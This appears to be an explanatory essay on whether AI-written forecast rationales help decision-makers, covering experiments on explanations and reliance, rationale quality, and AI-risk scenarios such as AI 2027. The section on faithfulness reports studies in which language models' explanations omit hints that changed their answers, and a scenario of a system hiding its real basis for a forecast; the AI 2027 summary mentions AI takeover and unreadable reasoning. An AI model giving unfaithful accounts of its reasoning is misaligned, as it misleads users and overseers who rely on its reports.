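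Each group had only about 20 students, but the gap of 2.4 questions out of ten is unlikely to be due to chance. If their scores varied by about 1.5 questions, as scores did in a larger LSAT experiment, the standard error of the gap would be just under half a question. However, ten questions is a small sample of possible arguments, and part of the gap reflects how badly students did when given only the answers.

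Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people choose the picture that completes a grid of shapes. In their study, 100 students worked either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Seeing the AI's answer improved students' accuracy substantially, but adding a written explanation did not significantly improve it further. Students who read explanations were the least likely to answer correctly when the AI was wrong, although the differences between the kinds of support were not significant.

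In a smaller study, 27 students answered a puzzle, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation in words or as a heatmap of the picture. When the AI disagreed with a student's first answer and was wrong, 33.7% of the students' answers were correct after they saw the AI's answer, and the same percentage were correct after the explanation. When the AI was right, the percentage fell from 64.8% to 62.0% after the explanation.

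Cohen, Feng and Bloch made stronger claims about the same research in an earlier abstract. They described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy, and said that explanations "substantially suppress" people's recovery from AI errors on the visual puzzles. They dropped both claims from the current abstract, which presents the effect of explanations as depending on the task.

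### A larger test with law-school questions

The larger LSAT experiment found no benefit from explanations. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people in the United States solve ten questions with help from an AI that got five of them right. Some saw just the AI's answer, some saw it with a summary of its reasoning, and some read its full reasoning before deciding whether to reveal the answer.

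| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Brier score of their confidence | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The summaries raised trust but not scores. The estimates are precise enough that a gain of more than about a quarter of a question is unlikely, whereas students' scores rose by 2.4 questions in the smaller experiment.

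People who read the full reasoning did significantly worse than the other two groups but thought they had done just as well. The reasoning they read came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that displays everything it writes while working on a problem, whereas the other groups used GPT-5. The full-reasoning group also had to press a button to see the final answer. Their lower scores may therefore reflect gpt-oss-20b's writing or the extra step, and not only the length of the text.

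All three groups had worse Brier scores than the 0.25 they would have earned by saying they were 50% sure of every answer. Their confidence was slightly higher when they were right than when they were wrong, and neither summaries nor full reasoning significantly changed that difference. So the explanations did not make people better at recognising their own mistakes, even though every question contained all the information needed to solve it.

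The two LSAT experiments differed in several ways that could account for their conflicting results. Cohen and colleagues paid students for each correct answer, while Fernandes and colleagues paid by the hour and promised a small bonus to people who guessed their own score correctly. One experiment's explanations summarized how a model reached its answer, while the other's commented on every choice. Of the two groups that saw only the AI's answers, one scored 11.5 points below the AI and the other scored 11.8 points above it, which left less room for explanations to help the higher-scoring group.

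Both teams deliberately chose questions that the AI would often get wrong. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that AI can now get every question on the test right. A person with an AI that good would do best to copy its answers, and reading its reasons could help her only by persuading her to copy them.

### Real forecasting questions

All those questions had known answers, but in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people make six forecasts on 21 November 2023 for the end of that year. These included the dollar's value in roubles, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea, and the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide. Participants could chat with an AI assistant throughout.

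Two groups had assistants built on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released that month. The researchers told one assistant to follow the habits of superforecasters, such as starting from base rates (how often similar events happen) and giving arguments for and against its estimate. They told the other to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had DaVinci-003, a much weaker model told not to make forecasts. None of the assistants could search the internet, and all these models are now about three years old or more.

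The table gives the size of people's errors, in units that make the six questions comparable. Lower is better.

| | Weak assistant without forecasts | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Average error without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Median error score, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
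| Median error score without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

In the planned comparison, the careful assistant reduced errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, with no significant difference between them. One question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate (a measure of its computing power), strongly affected this result. Many people guessed far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, and the overconfident assistant happened to encourage much higher answers. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference was significant. The researchers decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data.

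Surprisingly, even the deliberately bad, overconfident assistant helped people. When the researchers asked it the questions directly, it overestimated sea arrivals by 471% and AI papers by 322%. The careful assistant's own answers were closer on all six questions. The overconfident assistant's forecast of the number of flights was 46% too high, but people who used it had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.15 with the careful assistant and 0.39 in the control group.

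A likely explanation is that most people have no idea how many flights there are. Even an estimate that is 46% too high gives them a rough sense of the number's size, which prevents wild guesses. The medians fit this explanation, because a few wild guesses hardly affect them. Without the Bitcoin question, people who used the overconfident assistant had a lower average error than the control group but nearly twice its median error. The assistant apparently helped people who would otherwise have been far off, but misled others who would have been fairly close.

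A probability has to lie between 0 and 100%, so the importer is unlikely to guess wildly, especially when the forecaster has already given her 30%. She therefore stands to gain less from a poor assistant than these participants did.

The experiment also can't show whether explanations made the forecasts better. Nobody received the GPT-4-Turbo estimates without the conversation, so the gains may have come from the numbers, the reasoning, or a better model. Nobody forecast without an assistant, either. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with the AI helped people think, because the two assistants did about equally well on the planned comparison despite giving very different forecasts. Testing that would require a group that saw the same numbers without discussing them.

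### When a forecast rests on bad data

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations separately from the numbers, but they used language models as judges instead of people. A statistical model predicted a French household's electricity use one week ahead. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of which inputs had pushed each forecast up or down, and the same two models then judged the forecasts with and without those explanations.

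In one test, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when they saw the data and the forecasting model's track record, and 39.2% when they also read an explanation. Accuracy did not improve significantly in three other tests either, though the results were too imprecise to rule out a modest gain.

In one of those tests, some explanations were for a different week. The judges' average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence, which goes a little too far because the rise with the wrong explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). The judges were about as accurate with the wrong week's explanation as with the right one.

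Most worryingly, explanations made the judges worse at spotting misleading forecasts. The researchers produced these forecasts by corrupting the data so that past electricity use looked unusually low in cold seasons and unusually high in warm ones. The judges recognised 30% of them as unreliable without explanations, but only 15% with explanations. Explanations also led them to accept slightly more of the sound forecasts, 98.3% instead of 95.0%, so the text made them more likely to call any forecast reliable.

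The explanations correctly described how the forecasting model used the corrupted figures, but they also made those figures seem plausible when they should have looked wrong. The rationale for a strike at Port Ellery could do the same with a mistaken expiry date for the contract. If it explains how talks will run past that date, the importer may follow the story without questioning the date.

People might be easier or harder to reassure than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The result applies more directly to companies that use one language model to check another's forecasts before a person sees them.

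### Checking the reasoning

Relying more on the AI usually helps the importer only if it forecasts strikes better than she does. To do more than raise or lower her reliance on all forecasts alike, an explanation has to help her tell good forecasts from bad ones. That is easiest when she can check the reasoning herself. An LSAT question includes the whole argument and all the possible answers, so if the AI says that a conclusion follows from a premise, the reader can check that against the text. This probably explains much of the students' success in correcting ChatGPT-5.

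Readers could not check the income predictions in that way. One woman worked only 28 hours a week, and GPT-4o wrote that this "could imply a high hourly wage", but it could also imply a low income. A reader can confirm the 28 hours in the table but cannot tell from it which interpretation is right.

Having the information to check an explanation isn't enough, either. The visual puzzles contained everything needed to solve them, but readers had to match a verbal description to a grid of shapes, which may have been harder than working on the puzzle directly. Participants in the larger LSAT experiment could have checked the summaries against the questions but gained nothing from them, perhaps because they didn't check or checked badly.

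This account rests on comparing different experiments. None of them varied only whether people could check the reasoning within the same task, and Cohen and colleagues point out that their own two tasks also differed in the AI models, the explanations and the probabilities. None of the experiments gave people a probability for a future event, both with and without its rationale, and then scored the probabilities people gave in response.

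Most forecasts resemble the income predictions more than the LSAT questions. When a question is nearly settled, such as whether a month will be the wettest on record with only two days left, a reader can check almost all of the reasoning behind an answer. The importer can check only part of the explanation for a strike several months away. She can look up the contract's expiry date, count the past strikes, and redo the calculation that raises the estimate from 18% to 30%. But before she has to book, she can't check whether the employers will hold out for automated cranes, and the rest of the story depends on that.

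## When are decision-makers right to be moved by a rationale?

The importer needs to estimate the chance of a strike and also decide what to do. She can't learn from a bare "30%" what to watch for, what could make the figure wrong, or whether anyone can prevent the strike. Officials and executives often complain that they can't use such a number.

### A market that few analysts cited

For about a decade from 2010, American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, in which staff traded on the outcomes of world events. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market. Its funding ended in 2020.

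To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or a related forecasting programme. Bureaucratic obstacles, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts, came up in 60% of the interviews. Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56%, and people's uncertainty about how accurate the forecasts were came up in 48%. One interviewee called the forecasts "interesting, but not immediately relevant". Another said most high-stakes choices don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40%. The importer's choice could, because booking pays when the chance is above 20%.

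Only two of the 25 cited a lack of transparency, even though the market gave probabilities without the reasoning behind them. This is weak support for the idea that rationales would have saved the market. However, they were asked how to turn such projects into permanent programmes, which invites answers about budgets and management. One interviewee did say that readers struggled to interpret probabilities without the logic behind them.

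Samotin and colleagues also asked interviewees what an intelligence report should show beside a crowd's probability. Most answers concerned the method, including who the forecasters were, their track record, and the data they had used. Much of this would fit in a small box beside the number, without a causal story.

Some officials object to numerical probabilities. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) quote a memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency said it "does not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood in its products. They also describe a common worry that percentages create "illusions of rigor", making a judgment look more scientific than it is. A long rationale with hundreds of sources could create the same illusion.

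### The argument over bare numbers

Advocates of rationales argue that a forecaster's facts, reasons and models are often more useful than her final number. Forecasting tournaments discourage her from sharing them. They ask dozens of questions and reward only accuracy, so she gains more from roughly answering another question than from carefully explaining her last answer. A platform can average a crowd's numbers but not its arguments, so the published median may hide an unresolved debate. An executive can accept that the forecasters are well calibrated and still be unsure what to do with their forecast.

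Defenders of bare numbers reply that rationales take time to write and that many readers don't need them. Hardly anyone asks for the reasoning behind a 70% chance of rain, because weather forecasters have a long record. Even without a record, people can track a number over time to see when opinion has shifted, and compare conflicting numbers to see where discussing the reasons would be most useful. Decision-makers may also ask for reasons mainly because they distrust the number, in which case they may distrust a machine-written rationale too.

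Which side is right depends on how the forecast is used. If the importer trusts the forecaster and must book today or not at all, the 30% figure is all she needs. She also needs the reasons if she has to combine the forecast with other information, check it, or plan around it.

### What a rationale can add

A rationale can give her evidence she lacked, errors she can catch, signs to watch for, and levers for action.

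The evidence behind a forecast matters most when the importer has more than one forecast. Suppose a second forecaster also puts the chance of a strike at 30%. Both forecasters started from the 18% record of past contract rounds, and each raised the odds by a factor of 1.93. If both did so because of the January strike vote, the second forecast adds nothing and the importer should stay at 30%. But if the second forecaster didn't know about the vote and relied on separate evidence of equal strength, such as a breakdown in talks, the importer should apply the factor twice, which takes her to 45%. Moving to 45% would be a distortion if both forecasts relied on the vote, because she would be counting it twice. She can't tell from the two numbers alone whether the forecasters used the same evidence.

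She may also catch a mistake, such as a wrong expiry date for the contract. However, people who overrule a forecast are often too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines overconfidence in more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials. A wrong date is a safer reason to depart from the 30% forecast than a feeling that the forecaster has misread the union.

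A sign to watch for can be valuable even if it leaves her estimate at 30%. Suppose she learns from the rationale that 15 March is the critical date. There is a 40% chance that talks will have broken off by then, and the chance of a strike will be 60% if they have and 10% if they haven't. The overall chance is still 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, and on that figure alone she should book space through another port now for $2 million. But if she can still book at the same price in March, she should wait. She then has a 40% chance of paying $2 million and a 60% chance of going without a booking and facing an expected loss of $1 million. Waiting costs her $1.4 million on average, $600,000 less than booking now. It remains the better choice unless the price in March is above $3.5 million or the space may sell out.

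The date and the conditional probabilities would be enough for this, so she doesn't need a story. But those probabilities have to be accurate, and AI systems have done markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Knowing which causes can be changed matters more to people who can influence the dispute. If strikes over automated cranes account for 12 of the 30 percentage points, the employers could lower the chance of a strike by up to about 12 points by shelving the cranes, or by less if the union then struck over pay instead. The employers therefore need the cause to be right as well as the probability. A forecaster who relies on the record of past strikes could give an excellent forecast of 30% and still be quite wrong about the cranes.

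Some benefits of forecasting come from doing it, so people can't get them by reading a rationale. Harford compares an AI forecast to an essay written by a language model, because in both cases the person who asked for it misses the experience of thinking the matter through. He notes that scenario planning brings experts and decision-makers together to think about an uncertain future, and that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation.

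### Do good reasons mark good forecasts?

If better forecasters write better rationales, the importer could use the quality of the text to decide how far to trust the number. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested this on 55,463 human forecasts with written rationales from a geopolitical tournament held between 2011 and 2015. GPT-4o checked each rationale for 60 patterns, such as using past data to find a base rate or oversimplifying a complex situation, and scored each pattern 0, 1 or 2. A statistical procedure then combined these scores into one quality score, using weights the researchers had fitted to other questions.

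They compared this score with each forecaster's accuracy over a season and with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured against the median of recent forecasts on the same question. They also tested older text-analysis methods and human ratings. The table gives the correlations with accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure of the rationale | Single forecasts | Forecasters over many questions |
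|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o score, whole tournament | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text analysis, whole tournament | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o score, rationales that people also rated | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| People's ratings of those rationales | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o score, separate study with 2025 outcomes | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| People's ratings in that separate study | 0.19 | 0.33 |

A correlation of 0.19 means the score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the accuracy of single forecasts. Much of that variation is luck, which partly averages out over many questions. This helps explain why the correlation for forecasters is much higher. The importer usually has one rationale for one forecast, so the lower correlation is closer to her situation.

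The score was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by the quality of their rationales. Brier scores in the lowest group were on average 0.13 worse than the recent median's, nearly six times the penalty for misreading a sound forecast by 15 points. The gap was only 0.04 in the third-lowest group, and above that, accuracy improved little as rationales got better. A poor rationale should therefore lower the importer's trust in a forecast more than an excellent one should raise it.

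When a forecaster has a track record, it is a better guide to their skill than their rationales are. Forecasters' accuracy in one season had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, against 0.55 for the quality of their rationales. Picking the ten or twenty best-explained forecasts out of thirty did little to improve the group's combined forecast.

In the tournament, people rated longer rationales more highly. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the square root of word count, which was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. They also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, one of the clearest warning signs. But the comparison with GPT-4o was uneven, because GPT-4o was given each forecaster's probability and the human raters were not. The raters therefore couldn't check whether the probability matched the words, which was one of the strongest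 components of GPT-4o's score. In the separate study, where people rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts, their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than GPT-4o's score did.

The importer can make the same check herself. If she reads in a rationale that a strike is "possible but unlikely" and the forecast beside it is 70%, at least one of them is wrong.

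GPT-4o classified 77% of the rationales as using causal reasoning and only 19% as using statistical reasoning. Causal reasoning was not associated with poor accuracy. Forecasters did tend to be less accurate when they considered only the case at hand, so the importer should worry less about a rationale that includes a causal story than about one that leaves out similar past events.

An earlier study, *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022), found that top forecasters more often compare a case with similar ones and acknowledge conflicting arguments. Its preprint, *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, illustrates the first habit with a question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the summer of 2019. One forecaster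 speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017.

Among 485 paid online forecasters, accuracy had a correlation of 0.18 with using comparisons and 0.20 with weighing conflicting arguments. In the 2011–2015 tournament that the 2026 study also used, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. Giving more arguments for the same conclusion was a weaker sign of accuracy than weighing arguments against each other. Better forecasters also wrote slightly less about the future, though the correlation was only −0.09 among the online forecasters. The two studies agree well, but they share much of their data, so the second only partly confirms the first.

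Neither study shows that writing a better rationale makes a forecast better, since careful people may do both well. The rationales were also short and written by people, with a median length of 35 words in the 2026 study. A person who mentions a base rate has probably looked one up, but a developer can instruct a language model to include a base rate and a counterargument in every rationale and to keep a modest tone. Those features would then do little to distinguish the model's good forecasts from its bad ones.

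### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

People don't always describe their own reasoning accurately. In the tournament's last year, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered similar past cases. Their answers correlated only 0.29 with the comparisons that Karvetski and colleagues detected in their rationales, and predicted accuracy less than half as well as those comparisons did.

Researchers who study this problem in language models call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the answer. Faithfulness is different from truth, because a faithful explanation can describe mistaken reasoning, and an explanation containing only true statements can leave out what decided the answer.

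To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers commonly ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint added, such as that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models' unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than their faithful ones.

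Young then tested 12 open-weight models using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The share of explanations that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the least faithful model to 89.9% for the most faithful. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did. When the hint played on a model's tendency to agree with people, only 53.9% of explanations acknowledged it.

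These models write out their thinking before answering. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the answers. A published rationale is usually more like the answer than the thinking, so a customer may never see the admission. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer, but the answers may also omit it because they are shorter. A keyword search can also count a passing mention of a hint as an admission. The choice of method affects the results. When Young judged the faithfulness of the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

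The hint test may also be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues from tests on small models that a model's step-by-step reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider a fact that then changes its answer. If the model reports the fact but not the hint, its explanation is incomplete but not made up.

The percentages don't carry over directly to forecasts. They cover only cases in which a planted hint changed an exam answer, so a rate of 25% doesn't mean that 75% of all explanations are unfaithful. But forecasting systems are often given something much like a hint, the current price on a prediction market. A system could forecast 30% because the market is at 30%, then write a rationale about automated cranes that doesn't mention the market price.

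Even if the cranes didn't influence the forecast, the paragraphs about them may be accurate and useful. The importer can check that the contract lapses on 31 March and put the date in her calendar. But she can't use an unfaithful rationale to check the forecast, because she could correct the text without learning how to correct the forecast.

Suppose the importer discovers that the union never held the January vote. If the forecaster used the vote to get from 18% to 30%, she should go back to 18%, which is below her 20% threshold, and not book. But if the 30% came from a market whose traders already knew there had been no vote, she should keep the 30% and book. If she goes back to 18% anyway and doesn't book, she faces an expected loss of $3 million that she could have avoided for $2 million.

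With a machine, she can also rerun the forecast with the vote removed from its sources. If the forecast falls to about 18%, the vote mattered, as stated in the rationale. If it stays near 30%, something else produced the forecast. She would need several runs of each version, because the forecasts vary from run to run.

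## Do stories change how people judge the risk from AI?

People who debate the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI rely heavily on arguments and stories, because they have no past cases to count and may never learn which estimate was right. The importer, by contrast, can count past dockworkers' strikes and will know by the end of June whether the dockworkers went on strike this time.

The best-known story is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues (2025). A fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each of which speeds up research on the next. The story splits into a "race" ending, in which AI wipes out humanity, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, the blogger who asked an AI system about respiratory infections, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.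 In their 2026 introduction to a sequel, Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including the US vice-president, JD Vance.

Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In the comments on an AI Futures Project blog post, a reader accused the authors, who had written the scenario, of telling everyone there was a year left, or maybe two. One of them replied that 2027 had never been their median date. His median for human-level AI was 2028, and a colleague's was 2030 or 2032. According to a note added to the scenario in November 2025, the authors saw 2027 only as the most likely single year.

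An event can be unlikely to happen by the end of its most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the event happens by the end of that year. A story has to put the event in a particular year, and a reader who remembers that year can easily forget the 70% chance that the event happens later.

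### Eight steps at 5% each

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomes the attempt to prompt people to act but calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He argues that it uses narrative technique where it should have used forecasting. In his account, each AI system is more impressive than the last, but the authors don't explain how anyone would build it, and the story tends to move to the president's briefings when a technical explanation is due.

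Marcus also found that the story sounds more certain than one of its own appendices, where forecasters estimate when AI will surpass the best human programmers. Only one of them gave this as much as a 50% chance of happening by 2027, and all of them allowed that it might not happen until after 2050.

He then estimates the probability of the whole dark scenario. He supposes that it needs eight developments, gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous, and treats them as independent "for simplicity". The chance of all eight is

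0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004,

or about one in 26 billion. Marcus concludes that the chance of such an ending within a decade is "indistinguishable from zero".

Multiplying probabilities is a good defence against the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more likely than one of its parts. But each probability should assume that the earlier steps have happened, which can put it far above 5%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research speeds up enormously. If it does, each of the eight steps has a 50% chance, and if it doesn't, none of them happens. Each step still has a 5% chance overall, as Marcus assumes. But the chance of all eight is 0.10 × 0.5⁸, or about one in 2,600, which is ten million times his figure.

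A catastrophe could also happen without some of the steps. In the story, AI systems learn to reason in "neuralese", which people can't read, and later take over in a bloodless coup. AI systems that reasoned in plain English could be just as disastrous, and so could a violent coup. If only three of the eight steps are necessary, Marcus's method gives 0.05³, or one in 8,000. He also notes that a missed step would push the timeline back, but his calculation counts a step that comes a few years late as one that never happens.

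None of this shows that the risk is high. Marcus's figure is the chance that events will unfold as written, and the scenario's authors call it one of many possible futures. Most people want to know the chance of a catastrophe by any route, just as the importer wants to know the chance that the port closes for any reason.

Someone who fears AI can use the same arithmetic to get an alarming answer. Suppose safety requires eight things to go right, each with a 95% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all eight go right is 0.95⁸, or 66%, which leaves a 34% chance of catastrophe. This calculation is no better than Marcus's, because both results depend mostly on which outcome the writer chose to divide into steps.

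### Scenarios as tests of a plan

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, defends scenario writing mainly as a way to find flaws in policies. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals sound sensible until somebody has to write down what happens next. While drafting a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. It revised the scenario to include a crash programme to develop that technology.

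The group compares a scenario to a builder's blueprint. A client shouldn't hire a builder who can't produce one, but a blueprint doesn't prove that the building is a good idea.

It also acknowledges that scenarios have drawbacks. A story follows one path, and nobody wants to read "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Readers therefore can't tell which events the authors think are likely, or which ones the ending depends on. Writers may become more confident while remaining confused about parts they glossed over. The group thinks the biggest risk may be that people fixate on one scenario. According to a footnote, the simulation heuristic can also make writers overestimate the probability of the scenario they have imagined in most detail.

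Its remedy is to write many scenarios that start from different conditions. Its next major scenario, *AI 2040*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. A reader of both works has still seen only three endings.

This is a reasonable defence of scenarios for planning, and it fits the fishery experiment, in which scenarios helped people choose strategies that would work in a wide range of conditions. But it doesn't show that reading *AI 2027* improves people's probability estimates. The group also believes writing scenarios clears up more confusion than abstract argument does, but it gives no measurements.

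### What a short argument does

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measured people's estimates before and after they read *AI 2027*. The closest evidence comes from shorter texts and one public talk.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again.

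Their estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. In the largest round, the arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest didn't change it. If those percentages correspond to about 100 and 75 people, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.06, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was third worst at raising estimates but was rated third most compelling, and overall it performed much like the others. So some of the change in estimates must have come from something other than the arguments' content, such as noise or a wish to please the pollsters. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking is unreliable.

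The answer format also affected people's estimates. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same point twice. People who chose from a set of ranges gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. The lowest ranges were "under 1%" and "1–5%", and the pollsters suspect that seeing these options made low answers feel more acceptable.

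In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed beneath it. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 kept it the same. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 80 tries. Estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments, but the pollsters did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. People read that experts give human extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. A commenter suggested that readers moved towards that number, which was far below their starting average. If so, a text meant to show that the risk is serious made it seem smaller. A reader of the Port Ellery forecast who starts at 50% might likewise come down towards the forecaster's 30%, however frightening the story beside it.

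### An evening at Harvard

A longer presentation apparently moved people further. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after the event.

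People chose from seven ranges for the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because the median couldn't rise from 50% by less than 20 points.

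| How much people had already heard about the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views of the risk the most. They had the most to learn, so a large change could be reasonable, but they were also the least able to spot what was missing from Soares's case. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The fall among experts comes from just two people.

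The survey had no control group, such as an audience that heard a talk against the book, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the arguments. Listeners may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. They had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares, who reported the results, acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure. One of them was also the speaker.

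The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs, but a persuasive but misleading talk would produce the same pattern. Similarly, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without making them better at judging those answers.

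### Vivid stories and frightening headlines

One experiment, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, used stories that a language model had helped to write. Tabi Ward led the project for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read a short story about one risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the use of AI to design chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

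All the stories raised people's concern, and those with a single victim raised it more (p = 0.016). The difference was only 0.06 on the researchers' scale, and no longer significant once they allowed for how vivid people found the stories. Vividness may explain the effect, but the researchers assigned only the type of victim, so something else about the single-victim stories could have made them both more vivid and more worrying.

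ChatGPT wrote the first drafts of the stories in June 2023, and the researchers edited them for consistency. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing machine-written stories about AI risk, but the researchers had no human-written versions for comparison, and they measured concern instead of probability. Someone who reads about a victim may reasonably care more about a danger without thinking it more likely. No study appears to have measured how a machine-written story changes readers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

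Some evidence suggests that stories of catastrophe don't draw attention away from other harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) describes three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential threats made people more afraid of those threats, but the same people still worried more about present problems, such as biased decisions and job losses. Headlines are much shorter than *AI 2027*, though, and someone who rates job losses as worrying when a survey lists them might not think of them unprompted.

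Giving people an early date for AI's threat to jobs seems, by itself, to do little to alarm them. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a March 2024 survey experiment in which some participants read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, while others read 2030 or 2060. Those given 2026 were not significantly more alarmed.

A scenario may make people think of ways to avoid its outcome. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a randomised test in which about half of 42 people first imagined being the US president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI. Everyone estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries. The results suggest that imagining the scenario raised these estimates, but the sample is far too small to settle whether it did.

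### Eight weeks of argument

Skilled forecasters with firm views hardly change their minds, even after weeks of discussion. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. It had 169 forecasters, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The two groups had large disagreements, so in 2023 the Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI to find out why.

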